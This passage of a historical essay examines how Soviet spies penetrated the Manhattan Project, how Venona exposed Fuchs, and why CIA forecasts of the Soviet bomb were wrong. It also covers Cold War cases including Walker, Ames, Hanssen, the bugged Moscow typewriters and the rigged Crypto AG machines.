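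The largest wartime case involved Clarence Hiskey, a chemist who worked on the project at Columbia University in New York and then in Chicago. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) reconstructs the case from FBI files and Russian documents. Former professors had told army investigators that Hiskey was "an out-and-out Red", but the project employed him. In 1944, after another tip that he was a Communist, army investigators saw him meet a man they later identified as Arthur Adams. Adams was an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, living in the United States under a false Canadian identity. When agents secretly searched his hotel room in New York, they found books on atomic theory and notes that showed some knowledge of the project.

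The army then used Hiskey's reserve commission to call him to active duty and sent him to a base in northern Canada. An investigator who searched his luggage on the way found seven handwritten pages outlining the whole project. The army confiscated the luggage, and Hiskey never reported the loss.

The FBI began watching Adams in late August 1944, after he had sent most of what he had. In June Moscow had received a letter from him with about 1,000 pages on film and samples of uranium and beryllium. In August the head of the GRU passed on another 3,869 pages from Adams. The FBI watched him for well over a year but never arrested him. A trial would have drawn attention to the bomb, the Soviet Union was an ally, and much of the evidence came from illegal searches. Adams slipped away in January 1946 and returned to Moscow.

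The Soviets may also have had a source in Chicago whom nobody caught. Adams stayed at a hotel there at least eight times between December 1942 and September 1943, before Hiskey moved to the city.

Weinberg came to the attention of security officers because he walked into a bugged house, Kamen because he met a diplomat whom two agencies were following, and Hiskey because an informant denounced him. An officer reviewing these cases in late 1944 could fairly have concluded that the system worked, but a spy whom nobody suspected, and who met only people whom nobody was watching, was much harder to find. The Los Alamos spies sent their information through an American chemist, a college friend and other intermediaries who had no official connection with the Soviet Union. Surveillance of Soviet officials was therefore like the alarm in the first section that covers only some of the ways in, and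 its failure to detect spies at Los Alamos was little evidence that there were none.

The project's secrecy also hindered the people defending it. The army did not tell the FBI what it was protecting, and Haynes says the bureau took a couple of years to work out that the Manhattan Project existed. An army team and an FBI team each followed Kamen to his lunch without knowing about the other, and the two teams met at the restaurant door.

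### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs was a German Communist who fled from the Nazis to Britain in 1933. According to the British government's *What's the Context?* (2020), he received clearance to work on the British atomic project from 1941. The National Archives in London date his offer to the Russians to 1942. If both dates are right, even a perfect investigation in 1941 could have found only his politics, because he had not yet started spying.

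Fuchs came to the United States in late 1943 with a group of British scientists and worked first in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he helped design the control system for the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In February 1944 he met Harry Gold, an American chemist and courier for the KGB, as historians commonly call Soviet civilian intelligence of the period. To recognize each other, Fuchs was to carry a book and a tennis ball, and Gold was to wear gloves and hold a third glove. KGB officers complained to one another that the plan was as silly as any they could think of.

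The KGB lost track of Fuchs when he moved to Los Alamos that year. It found him again when he visited his sister, and Gold then traveled to New Mexico to collect his reports. Fuchs worked in the theoretical division and wrote papers with its leader, Hans Bethe. Carr and McGehee (2021), in *The fourth atomic spy*, judge that he knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he had played a major part in developing it.

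Once the British had cleared Fuchs and the Americans had accepted him, the project depended on his loyalty, and stricter compartmentalization would have made little difference. Groves's rule was that "each man should know everything he needed to know to do his job". Fuchs's job was to help design the bomb, so the rule entitled him to much of what the Soviets wanted. Keeping him out of the colloquium would have limited what he learned about other people's problems, but he could still have described his own work.

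### Hall, Greenglass, Seborer and Koval

Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. His professors had recommended him, and he learned the laboratory's purpose only after he arrived. While on leave in the autumn of 1944, he sought out Soviet intelligence and had some trouble making contact. His college roommate made the first trip to New Mexico to collect his information about implosion and other parts of the bomb's design. Like Fuchs, Hall had passed his background check before he became a spy.

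American officials found Hall in decrypted Soviet cables but never prosecuted him, and the public learned about him when the government released the cables in 1995. Some former KGB officers had meanwhile published memoirs about a Los Alamos spy called "Perseus". An opponent's own account can be the best evidence of a theft, but Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, explain that Perseus never existed. Soviet and then Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive.

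David Greenglass was an army machinist who made models of parts for the implosion bomb. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, was an engineer in New York who ran a large Soviet spy network. The army already knew that Rosenberg was a Communist, so he could not safely go to New Mexico. Rosenberg and his wife recruited Greenglass's wife, Ruth, who could visit her husband without arousing suspicion. In late 1944, travel rules kept residents out of Albuquerque, but the army later gave Greenglass weekend passes to visit Ruth at her apartment there. Gold picked up Greenglass's information at the apartment.

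Compartmentalization limited what Greenglass could pass on. As a technician, he was not supposed to attend the colloquium, and he could describe little beyond the parts he made. But Moscow had other sources who could supply the rest. Haynes points out that an intelligence service with a single source has to worry that he is exaggerating or feeding it false information. With a senior physicist, a junior physicist and a machinist, Moscow could check each man's reports against the others.

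Oscar Seborer, an army electrical engineer, came to Los Alamos from Oak Ridge in 1944. His group developed the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators, and he helped monitor the ground shock from the first atomic test in July 1945. His brothers and sister were all close to the Communist Party, but that did not keep him out of the project, and he had trouble with security officers only after the war. In August 1949 the commander of a navy laboratory tried to remove him as a security risk, but a review board overturned the decision. Seborer sailed for Europe in July 1951 and ended up in Moscow.

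The FBI's first lead on Oscar Seborer came in November 1954 from Jack Childs, an informant inside the American Communist Party. Childs had gone to Toronto with Isidore Needleman, a Communist lawyer, and overheard a Canadian party official ask Needleman how to spell "Seborer". Over the next year Childs learned that Needleman wanted news of Oscar and one of his brothers, who were both in Moscow, and that Oscar had been in New Mexico. In late November 1955 Needleman wrote on a piece of paper that Oscar "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the paper. The story stayed in the FBI's files until Klehr and Haynes found it in a few dozen pages among tens of thousands.

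What Seborer passed is uncertain. In January 2020 a *New York Times* article suggested that he had probably known more than the other three Los Alamos spies. The laboratory's historians disagree, because their records suggest that he knew a good deal about the firing circuit, something about test instruments, and perhaps the general idea of implosion, which is far less than Fuchs knew. The laboratory's view is more convincing, since Needleman's "formula" is a lawyer's second-hand description.

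George Koval was born in the United States, but his Communist parents moved the family to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s. He earned an engineering degree in Moscow, joined the GRU and returned to America under his own name. After the army drafted him, he scored so well on its technical tests that it gave him further training and assigned him to the Manhattan Project. Haynes calls this "sheer luck". Koval worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and at a plant in Ohio until 1946, and reported mainly on plutonium production and on polonium initiators, small devices that help start the chain reaction. He had left his Moscow degree off his army forms, and because his identity was genuine, a routine check of his name and birthplace would have found nothing wrong.

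| Spy | Work | Main route | When the authorities found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Theoretical physicist, New York and Los Alamos | Harry Gold | 1949, from decrypted cables | 1950 |
| Hall | Physicist, Los Alamos | His college roommate, at first | From decrypted cables | 1995 |
| Greenglass | Machinist, Los Alamos | Harry Gold | 1950, from Gold's confession | 1950 |
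| Seborer | Electrical technician, Los Alamos | Needleman, by his own account | 1954–55, from an informant | 2019 |
| Koval | Radiation safety, Oak Ridge and Ohio | The GRU; details unclear | Years after he left the project | 2007, when Russia honored him |

The clearance system, the censors and the guards caught none of the five while they were working on the bomb. The list is probably incomplete. Haynes adds Russell McNutt, an engineer who helped design the Oak Ridge diffusion plant from an office in New York. Some cover names in the decrypted cables have still not been identified. The GRU's archives remain mostly closed, so historians know much less about its sources than about the KGB's.

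### How Venona exposed Fuchs

Venona began in 1943, when American army codebreakers started work on Soviet cables that they had collected but could not read. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers from a codebook and disguised them by adding other numbers, much as the British did with Naval Cypher No. 3. But the numbers the Soviet clerks added were random and came from a pad whose pages they were supposed to use only once.

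Such a cipher cannot be broken if it is used correctly. Suppose a clerk added a number from the pad to a code number, digit by digit without carrying, and sent the result, 5346, in a cable. If the number from the pad was 3856, the original code number was 2590. If the number from the pad was 1229, the original was 4127. Every number on the pad was equally likely, so every original is equally likely, and a faster machine would not help.

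The Soviets had sound mathematical reasons to trust the cipher as long as nobody reused a page, but during the war they printed thousands of the pages twice. When the Americans found two messages disguised with the same page, they could cancel the random numbers by the same kind of subtraction that worked against the British cipher. They still had to figure out what the codebook's numbers meant one by one, which took years and left many of the cables unread.

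By 1947 or 1948 the codebreakers were reading parts of wartime cables about a source inside the atomic project. The cables identified him only by cover names, but they showed what he had worked on and when he had moved. Very few senior scientists had worked on those subjects first in New York and then at Los Alamos, so the FBI soon settled on Fuchs.

By then Fuchs was back in Britain, heading theoretical physics at the atomic research center at Harwell. The FBI passed its information to MI5, the British security service. MI5's own investigation found no evidence that he had spied, according to The National Archives. He denied everything at first but confessed after several interviews, and his conviction rested entirely on that confession. Fuchs (1950), in *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, a statement he signed on 27 January, says he last handed over information in February or March 1949. On 1 March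 1950 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

Fuchs did not know Gold's name, but the description he gave matched a man the FBI had already questioned about industrial espionage. Agents searched Gold's home and found a map of Santa Fe that he could not explain. Gold confessed and told them about an army sergeant he had met at an apartment in Albuquerque. That led them to Greenglass, who named Rosenberg.

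This chain existed because the KGB, short of couriers, had broken its own basic rule and sent Gold to meet two spies from the same laboratory on one trip. Haynes thinks there would have been no Rosenberg case if the KGB had kept the two spies apart. Better compartmentalization would have helped the KGB hide Fuchs's theft of the design, which the Manhattan Project's own compartmentalization had not prevented.

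Venona had limits even after it succeeded. In October 1948 Moscow complained in a cable that its sources Hall ("Mlad"), Greenglass ("Caliber") and Seborer ("Godsend") no longer worked at Los Alamos. American codebreakers never read the cable, which became public only in 2009, through a researcher's notes from KGB files. Soviet agents had also told Moscow about Venona itself.

### Forecasting the Soviet bomb

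On 29 August 1949, while Fuchs was still free, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. American intelligence had been predicting the date for almost three years. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates.

| Date of the forecast | Earliest possible date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
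| December 1947 | 1951, almost certainly | None given, but probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate. Its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) called even mid-1950 only "remotely possible". Burr (2009) found that on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA repeated its forecast of mid-1953.

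By then another branch of the government had evidence that the forecast was wrong. On 3 September an air force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska had picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The dust triggered the 112th alert of a new detection system, and the previous 111 all had natural causes. Scientists analyzed more samples before they accepted that this one came from a nuclear test, and President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. The Soviets were probably stunned as well, because they had not known that the Americans could detect a test.

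Misjudging the Soviet uranium supply seems to have contributed more to the mistaken forecasts than undiscovered espionage did. Prewar surveys had found no rich deposits in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain were buying up foreign ore, so the analysts believed the Soviets could not get enough for a quick program. The Soviets were in fact mining poorer but usable ore in the Urals.

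The CIA had evidence of a large Soviet uranium program. A source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was used only to make uranium metal, and shipping papers showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium plant. The shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts decided that the Soviets could not be running so large a program because they did not have enough ore. They relied on an old estimate of the ore supply, although the calcium shipments were new evidence that the supply was larger.

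The July 1949 estimate rested on better intelligence but was still wrong. A covering note from the State Department cites definite proof that the Soviets were making heavy water, which can be used in reactors that produce plutonium. If they used only heavy water reactors, they could not have enough plutonium before mid-1951. The note reports not even a rumor that the Soviets had graphite pure enough for the other main type of reactor, but says such a reactor could not be ruled out. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that the plutonium for the first test came from a graphite reactor in the Urals.

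Other Americans were even further off, for different reasons. According to War on the Rocks, Groves predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, because he doubted that their industry could support the scientists, and Truman thought they would never succeed. Many officials also believed that the Soviets had begun work only after the war. A RAND study described in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* found that the Soviets had started at about the same time as the Americans and continued through most of the war.

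The CIA's analysts were trusting in secrecy when they assumed that the Soviets would advance at about the American pace. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets might have a small experimental reactor. The Americans had first achieved one in December 1942 and had tested a bomb 31 months later. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, exactly the date that the analysts called "the absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. But the American timetable included the time spent on every method that had failed, and a rival who knew which methods those were could go faster. Even a rival without spies knew by then that a bomb was possible, and could read the official American report on the project, published in 1945.

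According to Steury, as late as July 1950, four months after Fuchs went to prison, the CIA's analysts did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the Manhattan Project. They also thought that the shortage of uranium would cancel out any advantage from espionage, so learning about Fuchs earlier might not have changed their forecast much. If they had accepted that spies had saved the Soviets two years, and had moved their forecast from mid-1953 to mid-1951, it would still have been almost two years too late. By this rough calculation, undiscovered espionage accounts for at most about half of the error, and mistakes about uranium, industry and the starting date account for the rest.

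In October 1949 Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, told a congressional committee that the forecast had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from the earliest possible date, and the committee's chairman responded by reading out the most probable date. Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets could have found the best method without outside help. Hillenkoetter credited the quality of Soviet science. That was a fair point, but the Soviets had also had help, some of which Fuchs revealed when he confessed three months later.

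### How much time espionage saved

Burr writes that intelligence on the American program saved the Soviets "a year or two". Other historians have credited Fuchs alone with saving them that much time. Haynes gives no number but thinks that espionage let the Soviets build the bomb in "a fraction of the time" and for a fraction of the cost. In his view they already understood the theory, and the spies told them which engineering methods worked and which were dead ends. This information was especially valuable to a country that the war had devastated.

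These estimates are hard to test because nobody can rerun the Soviet program without the spies. It is also easy to count the same months twice, because bomb design can overlap with production of the plutonium or uranium, and the slower of the two determines the date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country needs five years to design a bomb and four to produce the plutonium. Stealing a design that saves two years of work would bring the bomb forward by only one year, because the plutonium would still take four. Spies can also speed up production, and Fuchs, Koval and McNutt all knew something about it. The same difficulty affects any estimate of how much lead time an AI developer would lose to a theft.

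Even if espionage brought the Soviet bomb test forward by only a year, that could have mattered. According to Haynes, Stalin gave the bomb as one of three reasons for approving North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. If espionage saved a year or more, he would not yet have had the bomb without it. His other two reasons were the Communist victory in China and an American speech that left South Korea out of the area the United States would defend. Those would have been unaffected, so he might still have approved the attack.

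The secrecy that failed to stop the spies may have delayed the Americans by a similar amount of time. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had kept scientists from realizing that they could make enough uranium 235 for bombs, and that "we could have had it eighteen months earlier". Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics, and his figure is no easier to check than the estimates for espionage. James Franck, another physicist on the project, was more forgiving. In September 1945, before he or the army knew what Fuchs had given away, he told a conference that the army had been right to be unrelenting, but that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

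## Spies, bugged typewriters and rigged cipher machines in the Cold War

After the Second World War the best ciphers became much harder to break, so intelligence services put more effort into getting around them. The Soviet Union paid Americans who held cipher keys or knew the names of agents, and it hid sensors in embassy typewriters to read text before staff enciphered it. The CIA and its West German counterpart bought a company that sold cipher machines to other governments.

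| Case | Start | When the victims found out | Time undetected | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venona, betrayed by William Weisband | By 1948 | 1950 | At least 2 years | A former Soviet contact named him |
| US Navy keys, sold by John Walker | 1967 or 1968 | 1984–85 | About 17 years | His former wife called the FBI |
| CIA agents, betrayed by Aldrich Ames | April 1985 | October 1992 | About 7½ years | Bank records |
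| FBI secrets, sold by Robert Hanssen | November 1979 | Late 2000 | 21 years, with gaps | Information from a Russian source |
| Typewriters in Moscow and Leningrad | October 1976 | July 1984 | Almost 8 years | A warning from an ally |
| Crypto AG's customers | June 1970 | February 2020 | Almost 50 years | Leaked intelligence histories |

### The betrayal of Venona

Moscow knew of Venona by 1948 at the latest. William Weisband, a Soviet agent since the 1930s, was a Russian linguist at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking headquarters near Washington. He helped the teams there translate and could see what they were working on.

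During 1948 the Soviets replaced, one after another, the ciphers that the Americans were reading. Venona, which dealt with old cables, was a separate effort, but the codebreakers could now read almost no current high-grade Soviet messages. Weisband's reports are the most likely cause, though the Soviets might have planned some of the changes anyway. The FBI learned about Weisband only in 1950, when a man it had traced through a decrypted cable identified him as a former Soviet contact. Weisband spent a year in prison for ignoring a grand jury summons, but prosecutors never charged him with spying because a trial would have exposed the codebreaking.

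Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who was also a Soviet agent, came to Washington in the autumn of 1949 to work with the CIA and FBI. Officials briefed him on Venona, which let him tell Moscow which spies the codebreakers were close to identifying. One was Donald Maclean, a British diplomat, who fled to the Soviet Union in May 1951, just before MI5 was due to question him.

Moscow could warn its spies and change its ciphers, but it could not take back the cables that the Americans had already collected. Work on them continued until 1980. Secrecy around Venona may still have been useful after Philby left Washington in 1951, because the Soviets could no longer easily learn how much more the Americans had read.

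### John Walker and the navy's keys

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell cipher keys. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* dates the Soviet ability to read the navy's messages from 1967 to 1984, while Maneki (2012), in *Learning from the Enemy*, dates the spying from 1968 to 1985. The navy changed its keys every day but distributed them in advance, so Walker could photograph keys that ships had not yet used. The Soviets also needed to know how the cipher machines worked. North Korea captured several machines with the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in January 1968 and very probably shared them with the Soviets.

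The US Navy's keys had been stolen, as the German navy had wrongly imagined of its own keys in 1943, but the US Navy did not suspect it. This may be partly because the United States and the Soviet Union were not at war. Losing U-boats had given the Germans a reason to investigate, whereas the Soviets could read American messages for years without sinking any ships.

Walker kept his access after he retired from the navy in 1976 by recruiting others, including his friend Jerry Whitworth, his brother Arthur and his son Michael. The ring reportedly helped the Soviets decipher more than a million messages. The KGB paid Walker about $1 million, according to FBI Studies' *Windflyer* (2015). Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, said the KGB considered the ring the most important operation in its history.

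Walker's wife, Barbara, had known about his spying almost from the beginning and had gone with him on trips to do it. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) recounts that his Soviet handlers warned him she was the weak link. They had divorced by the time she called the FBI in November 1984. The local office at first filed her report away, but the FBI arrested Walker the following May. No navy inspection or review of the ciphers had raised the alarm.

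The navy already had rules that might have stopped him. One required two people to be present when anyone destroyed secret material, so that nobody could keep a copy. After the arrests, the Pentagon conceded in an order quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* that following the procedures "might have denied the Soviets access". Maneki describes how casually some crews treated another safeguard. Keys for future days came in a canister designed to reveal tampering, and the custodian was supposed to take out only the current day's key. When an NSA chemist visited the USS *Mount Whitney* in 1984, the custodian had removed all the keys, and he praised the canisters' plastic bags, which he used for fish bait.

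Officials first assessed the loss as "very serious" but not catastrophic, according to *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached*. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered a cut of 10%, or about 430,000, in the number of people cleared to see secrets. By June 1985 he thought the damage was worse than he had first believed, and intelligence experts quoted in *Assessing harm from spying case* (1985) doubted that the government would ever establish its full extent.

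### Aldrich Ames and the lost agents

Aldrich Ames worked in a CIA branch that checked whether the agency's Soviet operations were secure, so he knew about nearly all of its Soviet agents. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), he was worried about debts when he offered the KGB information for $50,000 in April 1985. On 13 June he gave a Soviet diplomat documents identifying more than ten CIA and FBI sources. He had been able to carry five to seven pounds of paper out of headquarters in plastic bags because the CIA no longer checked what employees took home.

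The KGB soon began arresting the agents, which misled the CIA. Its specialists thought a service with a spy inside the agency would never draw attention to him by arresting everyone he had named. Their reasoning was sound, and Ames's KGB handlers told him they regretted the arrests. The handlers believed their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

The CIA considered several other explanations:

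- Edward Lee Howard, a trainee whom the CIA had dismissed in 1983, had betrayed its agents. He really had sold secrets to the KGB, but he had not known about all the agents who disappeared.
- The KGB was reading the CIA's communications. The agency tested this in late 1985 and saw no reaction from the KGB.
- Mistakes in each operation had exposed the agent. A senior officer who reviewed the cases found problems in every one.
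- Marine guards had let the KGB into the embassy in Moscow. One of them, Clayton Lonetree, confessed in December 1986 to a relationship with the KGB, and investigators spent months on the theory before most of them gave it up.

By mid-1988 the investigators had counted 16 lost agents. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, which left six he could not have betrayed. Mistakes by the agents or their handlers were a weak explanation for those six, because few espionage operations are flawless and a reviewer who looks for mistakes will usually find some. The investigators needed to know whether fewer mistakes had been made with the agents who survived, but they never compared the two groups comprehensively.

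The agency responded to the losses in January 1986 by sharply reducing the number of people who knew about new Soviet agents, and the new agents seemed to survive. Some officials later concluded that the problem, whatever it was, had gone away. It was also possible that the same spy was still there but couldn't see the new files.

The KGB also worked to protect Ames. It spread the word internally that Howard was to blame, and had one arrested agent contact someone in the United States as if he were free. In June 1988 a KGB officer told the CIA that poor technique had caused five of the losses, and the agency took about two years to analyze his story. Investigators recognized some of these tricks but were no closer to concluding that the KGB was hiding a spy in the CIA.

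In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames was living beyond his means. Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. The only investigator on the case found three large currency transactions, then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over. When he came back he had to follow other leads. The investigator had also spent a year looking into another officer with unexplained wealth, whose spouse turned out to have an inheritance. That may have made Ames's story of his wife's rich Colombian family sound more credible.

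Ames passed lie detector tests in 1986 and 1991. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, from very limited information, that Ames's wife's family was prominent and financially stable. The investigators put the inquiry into Ames on hold, although neither the tests nor the report explained where his money had come from.

A joint CIA and FBI team had meanwhile listed 198 employees with access to the lost cases and picked out 29 for closer attention, including Ames. The team obtained his bank records in August 1992 and found large deposits, many made after his officially approved lunches with the Soviet diplomat. By October the team was fairly certain he was the spy, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994. The Soviets had executed ten of the agents he betrayed, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that he had done more damage than any other spy in the CIA's history.

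### Robert Hanssen and the wrong suspect

Howard's treason had helped to hide Ames, whose own treason then helped to hide Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who specialized in Soviet espionage. In June 1985 Ames identified the FBI's two best Soviet sources, both KGB officers. Hanssen confirmed the information when he named the same men in October.

The FBI learned of their arrests in late 1986 and set up a six-person task force. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), the bureau controlled its documents so poorly that the team could not work out who in the FBI had seen the two men's files. It therefore investigated no FBI employee who knew about the men. In September 1987 the team reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. That was accurate but gave almost no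 reassurance, because the team had not been able to identify whom to investigate.

After Ames's arrest the FBI searched for another Russian spy, reportedly even more damaging, and decided early on that the spy worked for the CIA. The inspector general considered it understandable, given the evidence available, that the FBI first suspected a particular CIA officer. A long investigation produced no conclusive proof, but the agents became more convinced that he was the spy. They sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented him as a major spy and asked whether it could prosecute him. The report did not mention that several senior FBI managers had serious doubts. The FBI later exonerated him.

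The FBI overlooked several signs that pointed to Hanssen:

- In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. A supervisor dismissed the concern.
- In 1993 Hanssen approached a Russian military intelligence officer in a garage and said he was an FBI agent who had spied for the KGB. Russia complained to Washington, but the FBI's investigation failed to identify him. Hanssen followed its progress on the bureau's computers.
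- He searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address to see whether he was under suspicion. The system could record such searches, but the bureau rarely checked the records unless someone had already made an accusation.

In 1999 Hanssen learned from the same system that the FBI was pursuing the innocent CIA officer. By his own account, he decided to warn the KGB to "save" the man.

The FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000, after a Russian source sold it material from the KGB's file on its anonymous American spy. Agents arrested him on 18 February 2001, more than 21 years after he first sold secrets. He had been inactive for about 12 of those years, between 1981 and 1985 and again for most of the 1990s, which gave investigators fewer chances to catch him in the act. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General still rejected the idea that he was a master spy. He had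 put the KGB's money in an account under his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

### Typewriters in the Moscow embassy

The Soviets got text from the US embassy in Moscow before anyone enciphered it by modifying IBM Selectric typewriters. A Selectric had its letters on a small ball, which tilted and turned to bring the right one to the paper. From its study of the captured devices, the NSA worked out how they functioned:

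1. When a typist pressed a key, six metal latches moved in a combination that set the position of the ball.
2. The Soviets had replaced these latches with nonmagnetic ones that had strong magnets in their tips. Sensors inside a hollowed-out metal bar detected how the magnets moved.
3. A circuit in the bar reduced each movement to four binary digits and stored up to eight characters.
4. When the store was full, a transmitter sent the characters by radio to a nearby listening post in a very short burst.

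Four binary digits allow only 16 combinations, fewer than the number of letters in the alphabet, so some characters had to share a code. The Soviets probably used the surrounding text to decide between them. The device also missed spaces and hyphens, because the ball did not move when someone typed them. But these gaps were much easier to overcome than a modern cipher. Even a perfect cipher machine would not have protected the text, because the device captured it as it was typed.

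The first typewriter to be bugged left for Moscow in October 1976. The Soviets probably installed the bugs while their customs officials held the typewriters. A skilled technician could install one in half an hour. The Soviets produced five versions of the bug over the years. The NSA found 16 bugged typewriters, 13 in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate.

American security teams had inspected the embassy during this period, but some of their equipment dated from the 1950s and could not detect such short transmissions. The Soviets hid the signals among those of their television stations and could turn the bugs off by remote control when inspectors came. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in an embassy chimney but never discovered its purpose. That year a technician also examined typewriters. He assumed a bug would draw power from the typewriter, so he X-rayed only the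 motor and parts of the power supply. Maneki says he missed the bugs because they ran on batteries. By her own chronology, one of the four bugged typewriters then in Moscow used mains power, but he may not have examined it.

The Soviets' treatment of their own typewriters was also a hint. They forbade their staff to use electric typewriters for classified work and shipped the manual ones for that work in diplomatic bags.

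A warning from an ally led to the discovery. The ally had found a different Soviet bug in its own embassy in 1983. NSA analysts who examined it thought that such an expensive device was unlikely to be the only one, and that the Americans would be an even more attractive target. They proposed replacing all the electronic equipment in the American embassy in Moscow and examining the old machines in the United States. President Reagan approved the plan, called GUNMAN, in February 1984.

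The NSA told almost nobody about the operation. The ambassador learned of it from a handwritten note, and his staff thought they were getting an upgrade. In the spring, the agency sent about 10 tons of new equipment to Moscow in crates with microscopically marked staples, and shipped about 11 tons back. The embassy wanted 250 replacement typewriters, but the agency could find only 50, so it replaced the typewriters in the most sensitive offices first.

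About 25 people searched the returned equipment in laboratories and trailers in Maryland. Many expected to find a bug in the cipher machines, and they checked those before the typewriters. On the evening of 23 July, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, X-rayed the whole machine and saw the circuits in the bar. The coil was there because the Soviets had improved their bugs to use mains power, which also made them easier to find. The technician, who won a $5,000 bonus, said he had been lucky and could easily have missed the bug.

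The FBI could not establish when the bugged typewriters had arrived, which offices had held them or who had used them, partly because the State Department destroyed its inventory records every two years. Investigators therefore knew very little about the documents the device had exposed, although they knew quite precisely how it worked.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments that could not or did not want to build their own. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had cooperated with American codebreakers since the 1950s under an informal agreement with William Friedman, who had wrongly blamed enemy agents for the Cairo leak in 1942. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in equal shares on 12 June 1970. The CIA became sole owner in 1994.

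Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring explain in *Operation Rubicon* that intermediaries hid the purchase even from the company's employees, which helped the new owners keep its existing customers. They put the number of customer countries at over sixty, while Daily Sabah (2020) gives some 120 for the whole period since the Second World War. In the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed came from Crypto machines.

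The owners could read intercepted messages because the cipher had a hidden weakness. Like the German Tunny machine, an electronic cipher machine combines the text with a stream of key characters, so its security depends on the stream being unpredictable. The NSA helped design circuits whose output looked random but repeated sooner than it should have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer believed the stream ran for billions of characters before repeating, when it actually repeated after 10,000. A day's traffic of 100,000 characters would then use the same key ten times, and a codebreaker who knew the period could cancel the key by subtraction, much as the Americans did with the reused pages in Venona. The customer could still choose from an enormous number of settings and would see nothing odd in the enciphered text. The cipher might be quite strong against anyone who did not know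 about the flaw.

Several customers became suspicious. Syria complained about its machines in the 1970s, and a company engineer who visited Damascus apparently fixed their weaknesses without permission. The company fired him in 1977, after the NSA objected that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages. Argentina suspected its machines after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, but kept buying after an expert sent by the company blamed an old voice scrambler and said the main cipher machine was unbreakable. In 1986 President Reagan publicly described Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub, which gave Libya and other customers another reason to worry.

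In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing of the CIA's role, and held him for nine months. After his release he began talking to journalists about his suspicions. Some governments suspended or canceled their contracts, but Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, pointed out that a newspaper had reported the rigging in 1995, and called the later revelations "not new news".

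These customers had few good alternatives. A country without expert cryptographers could not easily test a machine for a hidden flaw, and finding none would not have proved the machine safe. Switzerland's neutrality also counted in the company's favor. Other manufacturers were not necessarily better. BND documents indicate that the agency also influenced an Austrian supplier, and the Dutch navy could read messages from an American company's machines. Replacing the equipment in every embassy would have been expensive, and a government that switched might have bought another flawed machine. The Soviet Union and China never became customers because they distrusted the company's Western links, according to The Guardian (2020). They could also make their own machines.

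The customers got proof in February 2020, when journalists from three countries published the contents of internal CIA and BND histories. Swiss ministers had learned the truth only a few months earlier. A parliamentary inquiry, reported by SecurityWeek, found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and that it later benefited from the arrangement. In 2019 a new director ordered a review of the matter, but according to the Swiss Parliament's report (2020), the service then played down its importance.

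## Long-undetected intrusions into computer networks, 2013 to 2026

Crypto AG's customers waited almost 50 years for proof that their machines were insecure, but such a famous case is a poor guide to how long a compromise usually goes unnoticed. Investigators of computer network break-ins have measured this as dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that organizations hire to investigate break-ins.

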